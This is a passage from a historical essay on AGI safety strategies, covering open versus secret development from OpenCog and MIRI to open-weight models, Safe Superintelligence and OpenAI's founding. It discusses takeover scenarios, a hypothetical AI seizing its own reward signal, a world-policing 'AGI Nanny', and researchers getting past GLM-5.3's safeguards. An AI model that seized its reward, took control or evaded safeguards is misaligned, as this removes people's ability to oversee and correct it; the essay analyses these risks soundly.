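The third measure, a stable hierarchy of goals, deliberately departs from human psychology. People pursue conflicting goals, drop them, and are often wrong about which ones they are pursuing. They also tend to abuse great power when nobody is watching. Goertzel and Pitt wanted programmers to give the AI one or more top goals, from which it would work out its own subgoals. Much of its activity would serve these goals, but it could also act spontaneously after checking that doing so would not damage them.

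Goertzel and Pitt suggested keeping the top goals stable by embedding each one in a network of related concepts. If the goal of helping people is connected to thousands of memories of what help involves, deleting the goal will leave much of its influence in place. They also proposed a top goal of understanding the other top goals better, so that the AI could balance them when they conflict. This partly resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 design, in which the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a best guess. But embedding goals in a network would also make a bad goal hard to remove, and Goertzel and Pitt did not explain how programmers would correct a mistake that had spread through the network.

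They also admitted that an AI with explicit goals might not follow them. OpenCog was far from testing whether an AI would follow a goal of Friendliness. Its developers took the game characters' needs, such as energy, certainty and company, from a theory by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, and had not chosen them to make the characters friendly.

The fourth measure is to keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow and to involve people closely. Goertzel and Pitt thought an AI was more likely to go wrong if it rewrote itself in isolation, so they wanted it to have a built-in desire to consult humans and other AIs first. They pointed out that this is nearly the opposite of locking an AI in a box.

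Consulting people slows an AI down. If it needs a day to prepare each change and its human partners need a week to review it, the AI will make about 45 changes a year. A copy that skips the review will make 365. In an open-source project, anyone can make such a copy by deleting the code that requires consultation. The measure therefore works only if the original stays ahead for some other reason, such as having much more hardware, or if somebody can stop the copy.

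Goertzel and Pitt proposed three more measures, which involve other people and other AIs. The AI would be closely connected to what they called the Global Brain, the combination of people, computers and the Internet, so that it could learn from many people at once. Its builders would encourage deep discussions between people who disagree, as in Goertzel's Coherent Blended Volition, and use the results to set its top goals. There would also be a community of AGIs with similar ethics and roughly equal power, which could correct any member that went wrong. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that this community would offer no protection if one member went through a hard takeoff and far surpassed the others.

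The last two measures concern timing. The eighth is to develop AGI and the theory of its ethics together, so that what people learn from each can be used to correct the other. One way to gain time for this would be an "AGI Nanny", an AI of at least human level with the power to watch and police the world. It would forcibly prevent anyone from building more advanced AI until people understood how to do so safely, then give up control. Goertzel and Pitt asked how a Nanny could come to power ethically and what would happen if it misbehaved. The idea is also hard to reconcile with their distrust of small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, since somebody would have to decide when humanity was ready.

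The ninth measure, and the most disputed, is to build AGI sooner. Goertzel and Pitt reasoned that the same ideas take longer to develop on slower computers. If computers double in speed every two years, they will be 32 times faster after ten years, and an experiment that now takes 32 days will take one. People who start early have more time to think between steps. They also have a better chance of finishing before somebody who cares little about ethics can get the same result by brute force.

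The weakness of this argument is that starting early also brings the dangerous stage closer. Successful experiments attract money and competitors, as Goertzel and Pitt expected. Starting early gives people more time overall only if working with primitive systems teaches them about safety faster than it speeds up everything else. In a LessWrong thread named after the paper, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, one reader doubted that the approach would work if there was a hard takeoff or a serious "hardware overhang", in which far more computing power is already available than the first AGI needs. The prospect of an overhang is a reason to start early, before the hardware accumulates, but starting early doesn't help if the hardware already exists. Another reader noted that the advice happened to suit Goertzel's own interests, which is a reason to check the argument but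 doesn't refute it.

### Why work in the open

None of the nine measures strictly requires open code. Goertzel and Pitt called their preference for openness intuitive and gave three main reasons for it, but they did not claim to prove that openness was safer.

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt were skeptical of "self-appointed elite groups", even if the members were saints. They thought that public code gets more criticism than a private team can give itself, and that outside theorists can find specific flaws in a design only if they can see it. They also argued that secrecy does not keep AGI safe, because an outsider could take it by force, a leader could become corrupt, or a member could defect for money or power after a quarrel.

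The last reason is especially awkward for the Singularity Institute. Even if Yudkowsky could not be bribed, a small expert team has to trust every member for years, and one copied disk could end its secrecy.

Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a terrorist group could copy an open project and turn it into something terribly destructive. They thought nobody could rigorously weigh this risk against the benefits. They were somewhat reassured that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public and terrorists made little use of it. They thought this was because the people who join such groups can rarely turn published research into working technology.

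Hibbard had made a more political case for openness in 2008. Someone who acts for others, such as an elected official or a company director, may serve himself instead, and the usual protection is to make his decisions public. Hibbard argued that the people who design and pay for superhuman AI are acting for all of humanity, whether they like it or not. He thought that the law should recognize this and that humanity should be able to see the design.

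He also thought openness would be valuable even if Yudkowsky found the mathematical proof he was looking for. Proposed proofs often contain mistakes that other mathematicians find after publication, and a large community could check that the software met the proof's conditions. This is a good argument for publishing a safety theory, but it doesn't show that a project must publish everything needed to build the AI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. A project could publish its goals and safety methods but keep its code private, which would answer part of Hibbard's worry about corruption.

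Hibbard argued that good people should counter the risk of misuse by building AI faster than bad people, and that their AIs should then stop the bad people. As in 2003, he expected democratic governments to have the resources and the time to win this race.

Keeping the details of nuclear weapons secret had arguably benefited humanity, but Hibbard thought AI was different. The few who control a nuclear weapon have little to gain from using it, because they would destroy wealth and lose their legitimacy. A small group that used a superintelligent AI selfishly would lose nothing and become more powerful. Secrecy about AI therefore carries a danger that secrecy about bombs does not, though published code would still be just as useful to a criminal.

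Hibbard also drew on his experience with Vis5D, a program for displaying scientific data in three dimensions. He had released it as open-source software in 1989, and none of his fears about doing so came true. He admitted that this was anecdotal. Nobody could do much harm with Vis5D, so his experience is better evidence of how volunteers treat one another than of the risk of misuse. He was still campaigning in 2016, when *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) called for overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects.

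### Why governments seemed unlikely to stop it

Hibbard wanted both openness and regulation. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that governments would hold back AGI development. They considered the question separately for the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI was coming fairly soon.

They thought that before that moment, a government would not know what to ban, because nobody had a clear test for separating ordinary AI from early AGI. A workshop of a dozen specialists had failed to produce one. They also thought ordinary AI was too useful to give up. They could not imagine Washington forcing people back to the search engines of 1997, Wall Street abandoning its trading programs, or officials setting an IQ limit for video game characters.

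After that moment, AGI would be too valuable for a ban to work. Some countries would go ahead while others negotiated, and an AI project was far harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. A ban that only the more responsible countries obeyed might be worse than no ban, since the first AGI would then come from somebody less concerned with ethics.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is probably the closest thing so far to Goertzel and Pitt's Sputnik moment. Their main forecast has held up, since no major country has banned AGI research and the United States and China both treat leadership in AI as a national interest. Two of their supporting arguments have held up less well. The European computing threshold applies without any definition of AGI, and the huge data centers that the most advanced models need are hard to hide. Monitoring the largest projects is therefore more practical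 than Goertzel and Pitt expected, though it helps little once someone has published the finished model.

### What became of OpenCog

OpenCog produced working software but nothing close to AGI. Developers used parts of it for controlling game characters and for experiments with Sophia, a humanoid robot. Goertzel and his colleagues later began to rebuild it as OpenCog Hyperon, with a new programming language called MeTTa. SingularityNET, which Goertzel co-founded in 2017 to run a decentralized market for AI services, supported the work. Hyperon remains a research platform, and neither it nor the original OpenCog competes with the leading AI models.

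This is weak evidence against open development, because closed projects built on similar ideas did no better. Douglas Lenat, who created Eurisko, started Cyc in 1984. Its paid staff spent decades entering knowledge as explicit logic, but it did not reach AGI either. The approach that succeeded was to train very large neural networks. Volunteers can share programming work in their spare time, but they would struggle to provide the data centers this training needs, which cost billions of dollars.

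Some groups have still developed language models in the open. Volunteers at EleutherAI, who organized online in 2020, trained several and published the code and data, and the Allen Institute for AI has done the same with its OLMo models. These models have been very useful to researchers, but the most capable downloadable models come from companies that develop them privately.

### Open weights without open development

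Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set by training. Such models resemble what Goertzel wanted, except that the public usually gets involved only after the work is finished. For example, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23, 2026, and promised to release the weights by November 4. People who download such a model can run, study and retrain it, but they had no say in how the company trained it and usually can't see the data or the code.

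Open weights therefore provide only part of what the advocates of openness hoped for. A programmer could find a mistake in OpenCog's code by reading it and then send in a correction, but nobody can find a flaw in a neural network by reading its billions of weights. Outsiders have to test the model instead, and the company need not adopt their improvements. Hibbard's check on corruption is weaker still, because the weights don't show which behavior the company chose to reward, or why.

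People do get access to nearly the best AI available. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a public closed model had matched each leading open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights were released. No open-weight model had beaten that score by December 3, 29 days after the release, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

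The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

In October 2026, open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

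Gaps this short support Goertzel's distrust of elites in one respect, because no company can keep an ability to itself for long, and people who dislike its rules can soon use something nearly as good. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of openly released models. But a few companies still control how the models are built, even if some now choose to publish them.

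The risk that Goertzel and Pitt conceded has grown more than the benefits they hoped for. They were reassured that terrorists seldom have the skill to turn public knowledge into working technology. That skill is less of a barrier now, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets a finished system that can do much of the skilled work itself, whereas someone who copied OpenCog in 2012 would still have had to invent most of an AGI. In his 2010 essay, Goertzel said he worried much more about "nasty humans" misusing early AGI than about a hard takeoff, and such misuse is the danger that open weights increase most directly.

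Publishing the weights also lets anyone remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back, as AISI points out. GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak to begin with. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that researchers at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help people defend their systems.

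How much harm follows is still in dispute. In autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted in April, with open weights. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and he saw little public evidence of new damage. A wave of serious software flaws came to light soon afterwards. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He described a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. Finding the flaw is only one step in an attack, since a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, but the remaining steps need much less expertise.

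Goertzel and Pitt asked whether there was a meaningful middle way between open and closed development. In practice, the delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones has become a middle way. Fasano and colleagues write that the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Those organizations had a head start of about five months. Such a delay helps only if people fix the flaws before it ends, and its length depends mostly on how fast competitors work, which no single company can control.

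## The Singularity Institute's attempt to form an expert team (2003–2025)

The Singularity Institute was looking for only a handful of people, with a standard so high that possibly no one met it, while OpenCog's developers welcomed any programmer who wanted to help. Yudkowsky had decided in late 2002 that he was not ready to write the code, and he needed colleagues to help him work out the theory.

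In the early 2000s Yudkowsky wrote a notice for applicants called "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer". By readers' accounts, he spent several pages explaining that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and said the team would probably work in Java, an ordinary commercial programming language. Anyone short of genius could donate money or compete for a few lesser programming jobs. Yudkowsky later said he had picked Java because he expected the program to be very large. He had since come to think that anyone able to write an AI could write it in C, because AI was "not a coding problem". From then on he looked mainly for mathematicians.

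The notice also put off people the institute could have used. In December 2009, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation) warned that more than one brilliant person had not got in touch because they feared they weren't "good enough". Yudkowsky explained that he had meant his standard only for the final programming team.

He hoped to find that team partly through his blog posts on clear thinking and through LessWrong. When a reader suggested recruiting from Google, Intel or IBM instead, he replied that they were "not nearly high-end enough". But Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, later pointed out that several years of blogging had not produced one full-time Friendly AI researcher for the institute. The institute's representatives told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that they were still laying the groundwork,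 and that with the right team the project could cost several million dollars a year.

### Six requirements

Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute in September 2011 and soon became its executive director. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), he listed the main qualities the team's members would need.

| Requirement | Muehlhauser's reason |
|---|---|
| Very high intelligence, with mathematical ability probably at the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medalist | The team would have to create a lot of new mathematics. |
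| Trustworthiness | Most of the work would concern AI design in general, and could be dangerous in the hands of people who cared less about safety. |
| Altruism | The fate of humanity might be in their hands. |
| Hard work and determination | The problem is very difficult. |
| Deep commitment to reducing AI risk | Google or a hedge fund might otherwise hire them away, along with their dangerous knowledge. |
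| Unusual rationality | They would have to avoid philosophical confusions and work well as a group. |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. Muehlhauser called the people he wanted "superhero mathematicians" and admitted that the number on Earth who qualified might be "very close to 0". To see why, suppose 1,000 people have the mathematical ability and one in five of them meets each of the other five requirements. If these qualities are independent, the expected number who meet all of them is 1,000 ÷ 5⁵, or about 0.3.

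He therefore proposed to create such people. Mathematical ability seemed the hardest quality to change, so the institute would begin with people who had it and teach them about AI risk and rationality. It would then choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of those who became deeply committed, and try them out for three months.

One of the institute's research problems shows why it wanted new mathematics. An AI that acts only after proving an action safe might consider replacing itself with a faster AI that follows the same rule. The first AI can't check all the replacement's future actions in advance, so it needs a general principle that whenever the replacement proves an action safe, the action really is safe. If both AIs use the same proof system, the first AI has to trust its own system.

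A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes it hard for an AI to approve a replacement that uses the same proof system. A system strong enough to do arithmetic can prove "if this system can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. So the AI can't prove in general that whatever its system proves is true. It could approve a replacement that used a slightly weaker system, but that AI would need a weaker replacement still, and after enough rewrites the system couldn't be weakened any further. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013, and ordinary programming skill is little help in overcoming it.

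### Why the work would be secret

Muehlhauser's reason for wanting trustworthy people was also the institute's case for secrecy. In the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky estimated that about 10% of the work would go into the rule by which the AI would arrive at its values, and the other 90% into building the rest of the AI so that this rule kept working as it improved itself. Someone who stole the results could keep the 90% and substitute another goal, because a reliable method of self-improvement would be as useful to an AI whose goal was to cover the world in paperclips as to a Friendly one.

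Several readers of *Building toward a Friendly AI team* thought this plan would fail by the institute's own standards. One argued that if safety depended on perfect secrecy among even half a dozen researchers, the institute should not try to build the AI. If each of six people had a 2% chance per year of leaking something important, the chance that nobody would do so in ten years would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union despite the project's military security.

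Another reader thought losing a team member to Google might be good, because he could warn Google about dangers and tell the institute if he saw a flaw in its work. Others worried that companies would dismiss safety advice from a competitor as self-serving.

One commenter joked that if a donor asked about the project, the institute would reply that it had trained some high-school students, that its leader had written an excellent Harry Potter story, and that all its progress was secret. Yudkowsky had in fact written a popular Harry Potter story, which attracted some mathematicians to the institute. The commenter's serious point was that outsiders cannot tell a secret project that is succeeding from one that is getting nowhere.

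The danger of theft is still a good reason to withhold particular results, but withholding everything also gives up the outside criticism that Goertzel and Pitt valued.

### Who would catch the philosopher's mistakes

Dai's main objection was that the team might not be able to check its own work. The plan seemed to be for one philosopher, Yudkowsky, to work with a group of mathematicians, and Dai asked how the others would catch his mistakes. Dai thought the institute had reason enough not to build the team if it could not find a second person with skills similar to Yudkowsky's.

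Mathematicians can check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but Friendly AI also depends on choosing the right assumptions. A team might correctly prove that an AI will always maximize "human welfare" and still have the wrong definition of welfare. Dai also wanted people who strongly suspect that every idea has flaws, and would have chosen a more rational candidate over a more altruistic one.

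Muehlhauser agreed that Yudkowsky should not be the only member with his level of philosophical ability. He thought finding others would be harder than finding one-in-ten-million mathematical talent, but still possible. He also admitted that nobody knew how to teach the skill. The plan depended on this ability, but the institute could not measure it with a test.

Carl Shulman, who worked at the institute, thought that with plenty of money it could assemble a competent team from people he already knew. He was less sure that it could attract a large enough share of the world's best scientists. He noted that the Manhattan Project had 21 past or future Nobel laureates. AI was attracting much less talent than nuclear weapons had, so a small group could matter more, but the institute still had a long way to go.

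Dai asked how talented a team would have to be before its work did more good than harm. A weak team would probably build nothing, while a stronger one might build an AI it could not make safe, or leak a discovery that helped somebody else build an unsafe one. Shulman replied that talent probably mattered less than motives, background checks, a culture of clear thinking, and a policy of testing the theory before writing the code. He thought a small team's great advantage was that it could abandon a design it could not show to be safe.

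Dai still worried that the team might wrongly believe it had shown this. In cryptography, specialists still publish security proofs that contain errors or rest on a bad definition of security, despite decades of practice. A Friendly AI team would have less practice and a concept that is harder to define. Physicists could test a bomb in the desert, but a team that expected a hard takeoff could not run a comparable test and then correct its mistakes.

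### Whether olympiads find the right people

Many readers objected to the Olympiad as a standard. Contestants solve problems chosen for their neat answers, whereas researchers may spend years finding out which problem to solve. Some contestants have had private tutors, or parents who teach mathematics. One reader, a medalist in another international science contest, said two of his teammates had gone on to study medicine for the money.

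Muehlhauser answered that he meant a level of ability, not the medal, and asked for a better way to identify it in young people. One reader proposed original research. Another replied that a student's research often reflects a supervisor's choice of problem and careful guidance. A medalist who had helped select students for a summer program thought contests missed most people of similar ability but rarely picked out anyone who lacked it. This is a fair defense of contests as one way to find candidates, though they don't measure altruism or judgment.

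A young mathematician questioned whether the team needed to be so exclusive. New theories, he wrote, usually require a few people with original ideas and many more who can work out the details, so it would be cheaper to accept more ordinary mathematicians who met the other requirements.

The most radical objection was that mathematicians were the wrong people for the job. A commenter pointed out that the Wright brothers had made progress in flight with a wind tunnel, not advanced mathematics, and predicted that AGI would also come from inventors. This has been largely right about AI's abilities, since researchers have improved neural networks mainly by experiment. But it doesn't answer the institute's reason for wanting proofs, which was that a failed experiment with a superintelligence might leave no chance to try again.

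### Karnofsky's critique

The most detailed outside review came from Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, a potential source of funding. GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked about the institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend it (Karnofsky, 2012).

Karnofsky supposed that the team had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the team then switched the AI on. The definition of Friendliness might be wrong, or the AI might have a flaw in its picture of the world that appeared only after it had begun to change things. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and learn from the results.

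Karnofsky preferred a "tool" to an "agent". Google Maps, for example, scores many possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. A program can calculate which action would best achieve some aim and either carry out the action or explain it to a person. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. A tool with general intelligence might also help people solve the problem of Friendliness, making the institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

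He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "unFriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or make little sense. He compared working on it so early to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet.

Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but thought not trying was even more likely to end in disaster. Companies would have strong reasons to build agents, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. Yudkowsky argued that a safe tool would need the same specialists, people who could tell from a design's mathematics what it would do in the real world, such as seize control of its own reward signal. He compared Karnofsky's distinction to assuming that someone who analyzes sales for an orange company could not do so for a banana company.

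Readers added that a tool could be dangerous without acting, because people could carry out the harmful action themselves by following a complicated plan they did not understand. A systems administrator described a similar shift away from human judgment in his ordinary work. He first writes a program that answers a question, and once it proves reliable, he lets it act with as little human input as possible.

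Muehlhauser and the administrator were right about the incentives. Companies first sold language models that answered questions, and now sell agents that write software and use other programs with little supervision. But Karnofsky was right that people would learn a lot from building weaker systems, and AI companies now use their models to help with safety research. His comparison with Facebook was also fairly accurate, because much of the institute's theory concerned agents with explicit goals and has been hard to apply to neural networks.

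Much of Karnofsky's review was about the institute's competence. The institute taught rationality, but he saw few achievements to suggest that its staff were unusually rational. He advised donors who cared about such risks to put their money in a fund for future organizations. The institute largely accepted the criticism of its competence. Two former employees had stolen $118,000 from it in 2009, and it had since tightened its financial controls. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser said that when he phoned the institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He thought the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying". Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

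These failings count against trusting this particular team with the most dangerous project in history, which would be much harder than running a small charity. They don't show that the theory of Friendly AI was wrong. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

### From recruiting to research

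The institute became MIRI in 2013 and turned from publicity and strategy to technical research. It ran workshops, including an early one in November 2012, at which mathematicians spent several days on its open problems. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser said somebody had to start making technical progress because no one else would. He also thought that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and that universities took them more seriously.

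The November 2012 workshop led to a partial way around Löb's obstacle. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues replaced proof with probability, so that a system could hold beliefs about its own beliefs. For example, a sentence can state that the system gives that same sentence a probability below 1. The system gives it a probability of exactly 1, so it is certain of something false about itself. But it is also certain that the probability is above 0.999, or any other number below 1, so it is wrong by less than any fixed amount. They proved that a consistent set of such beliefs exists but did not give a practical way to compute one. The result was typical of this research in being far from a working AI.

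Karnofsky took part in the 2013 conversation along with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist (MIRI 2014). Amodei now runs Anthropic. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also thought that better safety techniques might let people make an AI safe later in its development, rather than from the ground up.

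Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that Google had trained, even if nobody understood in detail how it worked. Yudkowsky was mostly comfortable with this if the system only reported what it saw. He was much more nervous about using such methods to choose actions, especially changes to the AI's own code. He thought a team could start with a Friendly design and add learned parts, but doubted that anyone could add Friendliness to a finished, powerful AI.

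Today's AI companies do roughly what he warned against. They build a powerful network first and train it to behave well afterwards, and the same network interprets the world and chooses what to do. This method has worked well enough to make useful products, but that doesn't show it would work on a superintelligence. MIRI, however, never had an alternative system to compare it with.

MIRI gradually stopped describing itself as the future builder of Friendly AI. MIRI (2016) stated that its research was meant to help "the research community" design AIs that served human interests. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, later wrote that "MIRI isn't an AGI shop". MIRI's best-known result from this period was logical induction, published in 2016. This method assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them, much as a market sets prices before an outcome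 is known.

### Private research and the loss of hope

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would publish a result only after deciding there was a good reason to. He repeated the old argument that some discoveries might speed up dangerous AI, and added that researchers think more freely when they don't have to decide whether each new idea is safe to share. MIRI wanted to hire software engineers as well as mathematicians for this work.

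MIRI came closest to the secret expert team Muehlhauser had described with the research it began in 2017, although that research aimed to understand the problem better, not to build a superintelligence straight away. In December 2020, MIRI reported "limited progress" on it and said its leaders were looking for more promising approaches.

MIRI gave up this line of research when its leaders stopped believing in it, as Shulman had hoped a small team would. Stopping was easier than it would have been if MIRI had nearly finished an AI and a competitor had been close behind. Because the research was secret, outsiders could not learn much from its failure or suggest what had gone wrong. There is little reason to think that openness would have saved the project, however, since MIRI's published research had not solved the problem either.

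MIRI's failure shows that concern about safety and strong mathematical ability were not enough. It is limited evidence about expert teams in general, because MIRI never assembled the group its founders thought the job required, and the problem may have been too hard for anyone.

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote, under a half-joking April Fools' Day label, that humanity would not solve the problem in time. In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of research. He said the research field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt work on AI smarter than humans. A few months later, the group that had continued MIRI's older mathematical research left to work independently.

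### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience that made the case for a halt. They argued that companies grow modern AIs instead of designing them, and that training a network to behave well doesn't let engineers choose what it will pursue once it is much more capable. They compared this with evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with goals nobody chose would have reasons to take resources people need, and humanity would not get a second attempt.

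Their conclusion applied to everyone who used anything like current methods, including careful experts. They wanted an international treaty that would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. They also wanted to ban research into more powerful or efficient methods, and thought governments should be ready to use force to uphold the treaty.

Critics, including the philosopher William MacAskill, thought the comparison with evolution was misleading, because developers can examine many weaker AIs and correct what they find. Yudkowsky and Soares replied to such arguments that an AI too weak to overpower its makers may behave quite differently from one that could. Yudkowsky had raised the same worry about context with Amodei and Steinhardt in 2013. Success with weaker systems is some evidence for the critics' view, but its strength depends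 on how gradually AI improves and whether developers would notice a hidden problem.

The proposal brought Yudkowsky close to Hibbard, whose appeal to government he had attacked in 2003. The limit in Hibbard's draft law was roughly the speed of one H100 chip, within about a factor of ten of the new proposal's limit. But Hibbard wanted inspectors to license safe designs, while Yudkowsky and Soares thought nobody yet knew how to make one. In the terms Yudkowsky used in 2006, he had moved from a local strategy to one that requires most of the world's governments to cooperate.

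### Safe Superintelligence

Others still thought a small team could do it. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and promised not to let management work or the need to sell products distract them.

Like Muehlhauser's plan, this one relies on a few exceptional people working privately, but its founders had very different qualifications. Sutskever had helped create the methods behind today's AI, and investors trusted him with $1 billion in September 2024, when the company had about ten employees, and another $2 billion the following spring at a valuation of $32 billion. By comparison, the Singularity Institute's proposed team would have cost $5 million a year.

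Funding did not solve the problem of keeping people committed. Gross left in mid-2025 and joined Meta, which had also tried to buy the company, and Sutskever became chief executive. Muehlhauser had worried about this kind of departure, but a co-founder can change jobs without revealing secrets.

By the end of 2025, Safe Superintelligence had released no product and published little about how it would make a superintelligence safe, so outsiders had the same difficulty as the imaginary donor in 2012. The public had no part in building the superintelligence and no say in its goals, beyond what the law or the company's investors might require. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever suggested building an AI that cares about all sentient life, which would be a major moral choice for a private company to make.

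In the same interview, he was less certain about developing superintelligence entirely out of public view. He said the company might release its work in stages, because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it, and seeing it would probably make governments and rival companies take safety more seriously.

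## OpenAI's promise of broad access, and the problem of competing teams

Before he started a company that works mostly in private, Sutskever helped to found OpenAI, which promised to share its research with everyone. It opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Sutskever as research director and Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. It was by far the best-funded attempt to act on the belief that advanced AI is safer when many people have it than when only a few do. Its backers had committed $1 billion, according to its founding announcement (OpenAI (2015)).

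OpenAI was partly a plan to get ahead of Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and pay its staff as a startup would. A month later, in an email quoted in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he said the aim was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". This "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest to him.

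### Why many AIs seemed safer than one

OpenAI's founders wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills, and to spread it as broadly and evenly as possible. They said they would encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) posted a copy of the announcement the same day, in which AI was to be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

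The journalist Steven Levy asked the co-chairs whether they would be helping a "Dr. Evil" who used their work. Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the few who aren't, and he expected many AIs to restrain bad actors in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

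OpenAI's plan mainly offered people the use of AI. Each user would decide what to do with it, so, unlike under Coherent Extrapolated Volition, nobody would have to work out what humanity as a whole wanted. But professional researchers would still build most of the AI, and outsiders could check their work only by reading what they chose to publish.

Altman's comparison also assumes that defenders have time to respond. A town can deal with a burglar because he can't destroy it before people stop him. If one misused or faulty AI could do irreversible damage in a day, many well-behaved AIs might not help much.

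### "Should AI Be Open?"

Six days after the announcement, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined idealists in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from Model T Ford engine parts, and send instructions to every household. A bomb that isn't built exactly right usually destroys a hemisphere, and within a week both are destroyed.

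Alexander thought the founders should worry less about Dr. Evil than about Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Evil can use a superintelligence only if it obeys him, and nobody knew how to build one that would obey anybody. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Amoral and Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they are otherwise evenly matched. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers join him and give him a large lead.

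Publishing would eliminate a careful team's lead over its competitors. Suppose Dr. Good has discovered how to build a superintelligence but needs three years to make it safe, and Dr. Amoral is four years behind. If Dr. Good keeps the discovery to himself, he finishes the safety work a year before Dr. Amoral catches up. If he publishes it, Dr. Amoral can run the AI immediately.

Alexander's objection rested on two possibilities. One was a hard takeoff, which would leave hardly any time when many people had useful AIs of similar ability. Like Yudkowsky, he cited the rapid evolution of human intelligence as a precedent. He thought researchers might need only a few basic principles to build an AI as intelligent as a cow, and could then make it more intelligent by adding hardware.

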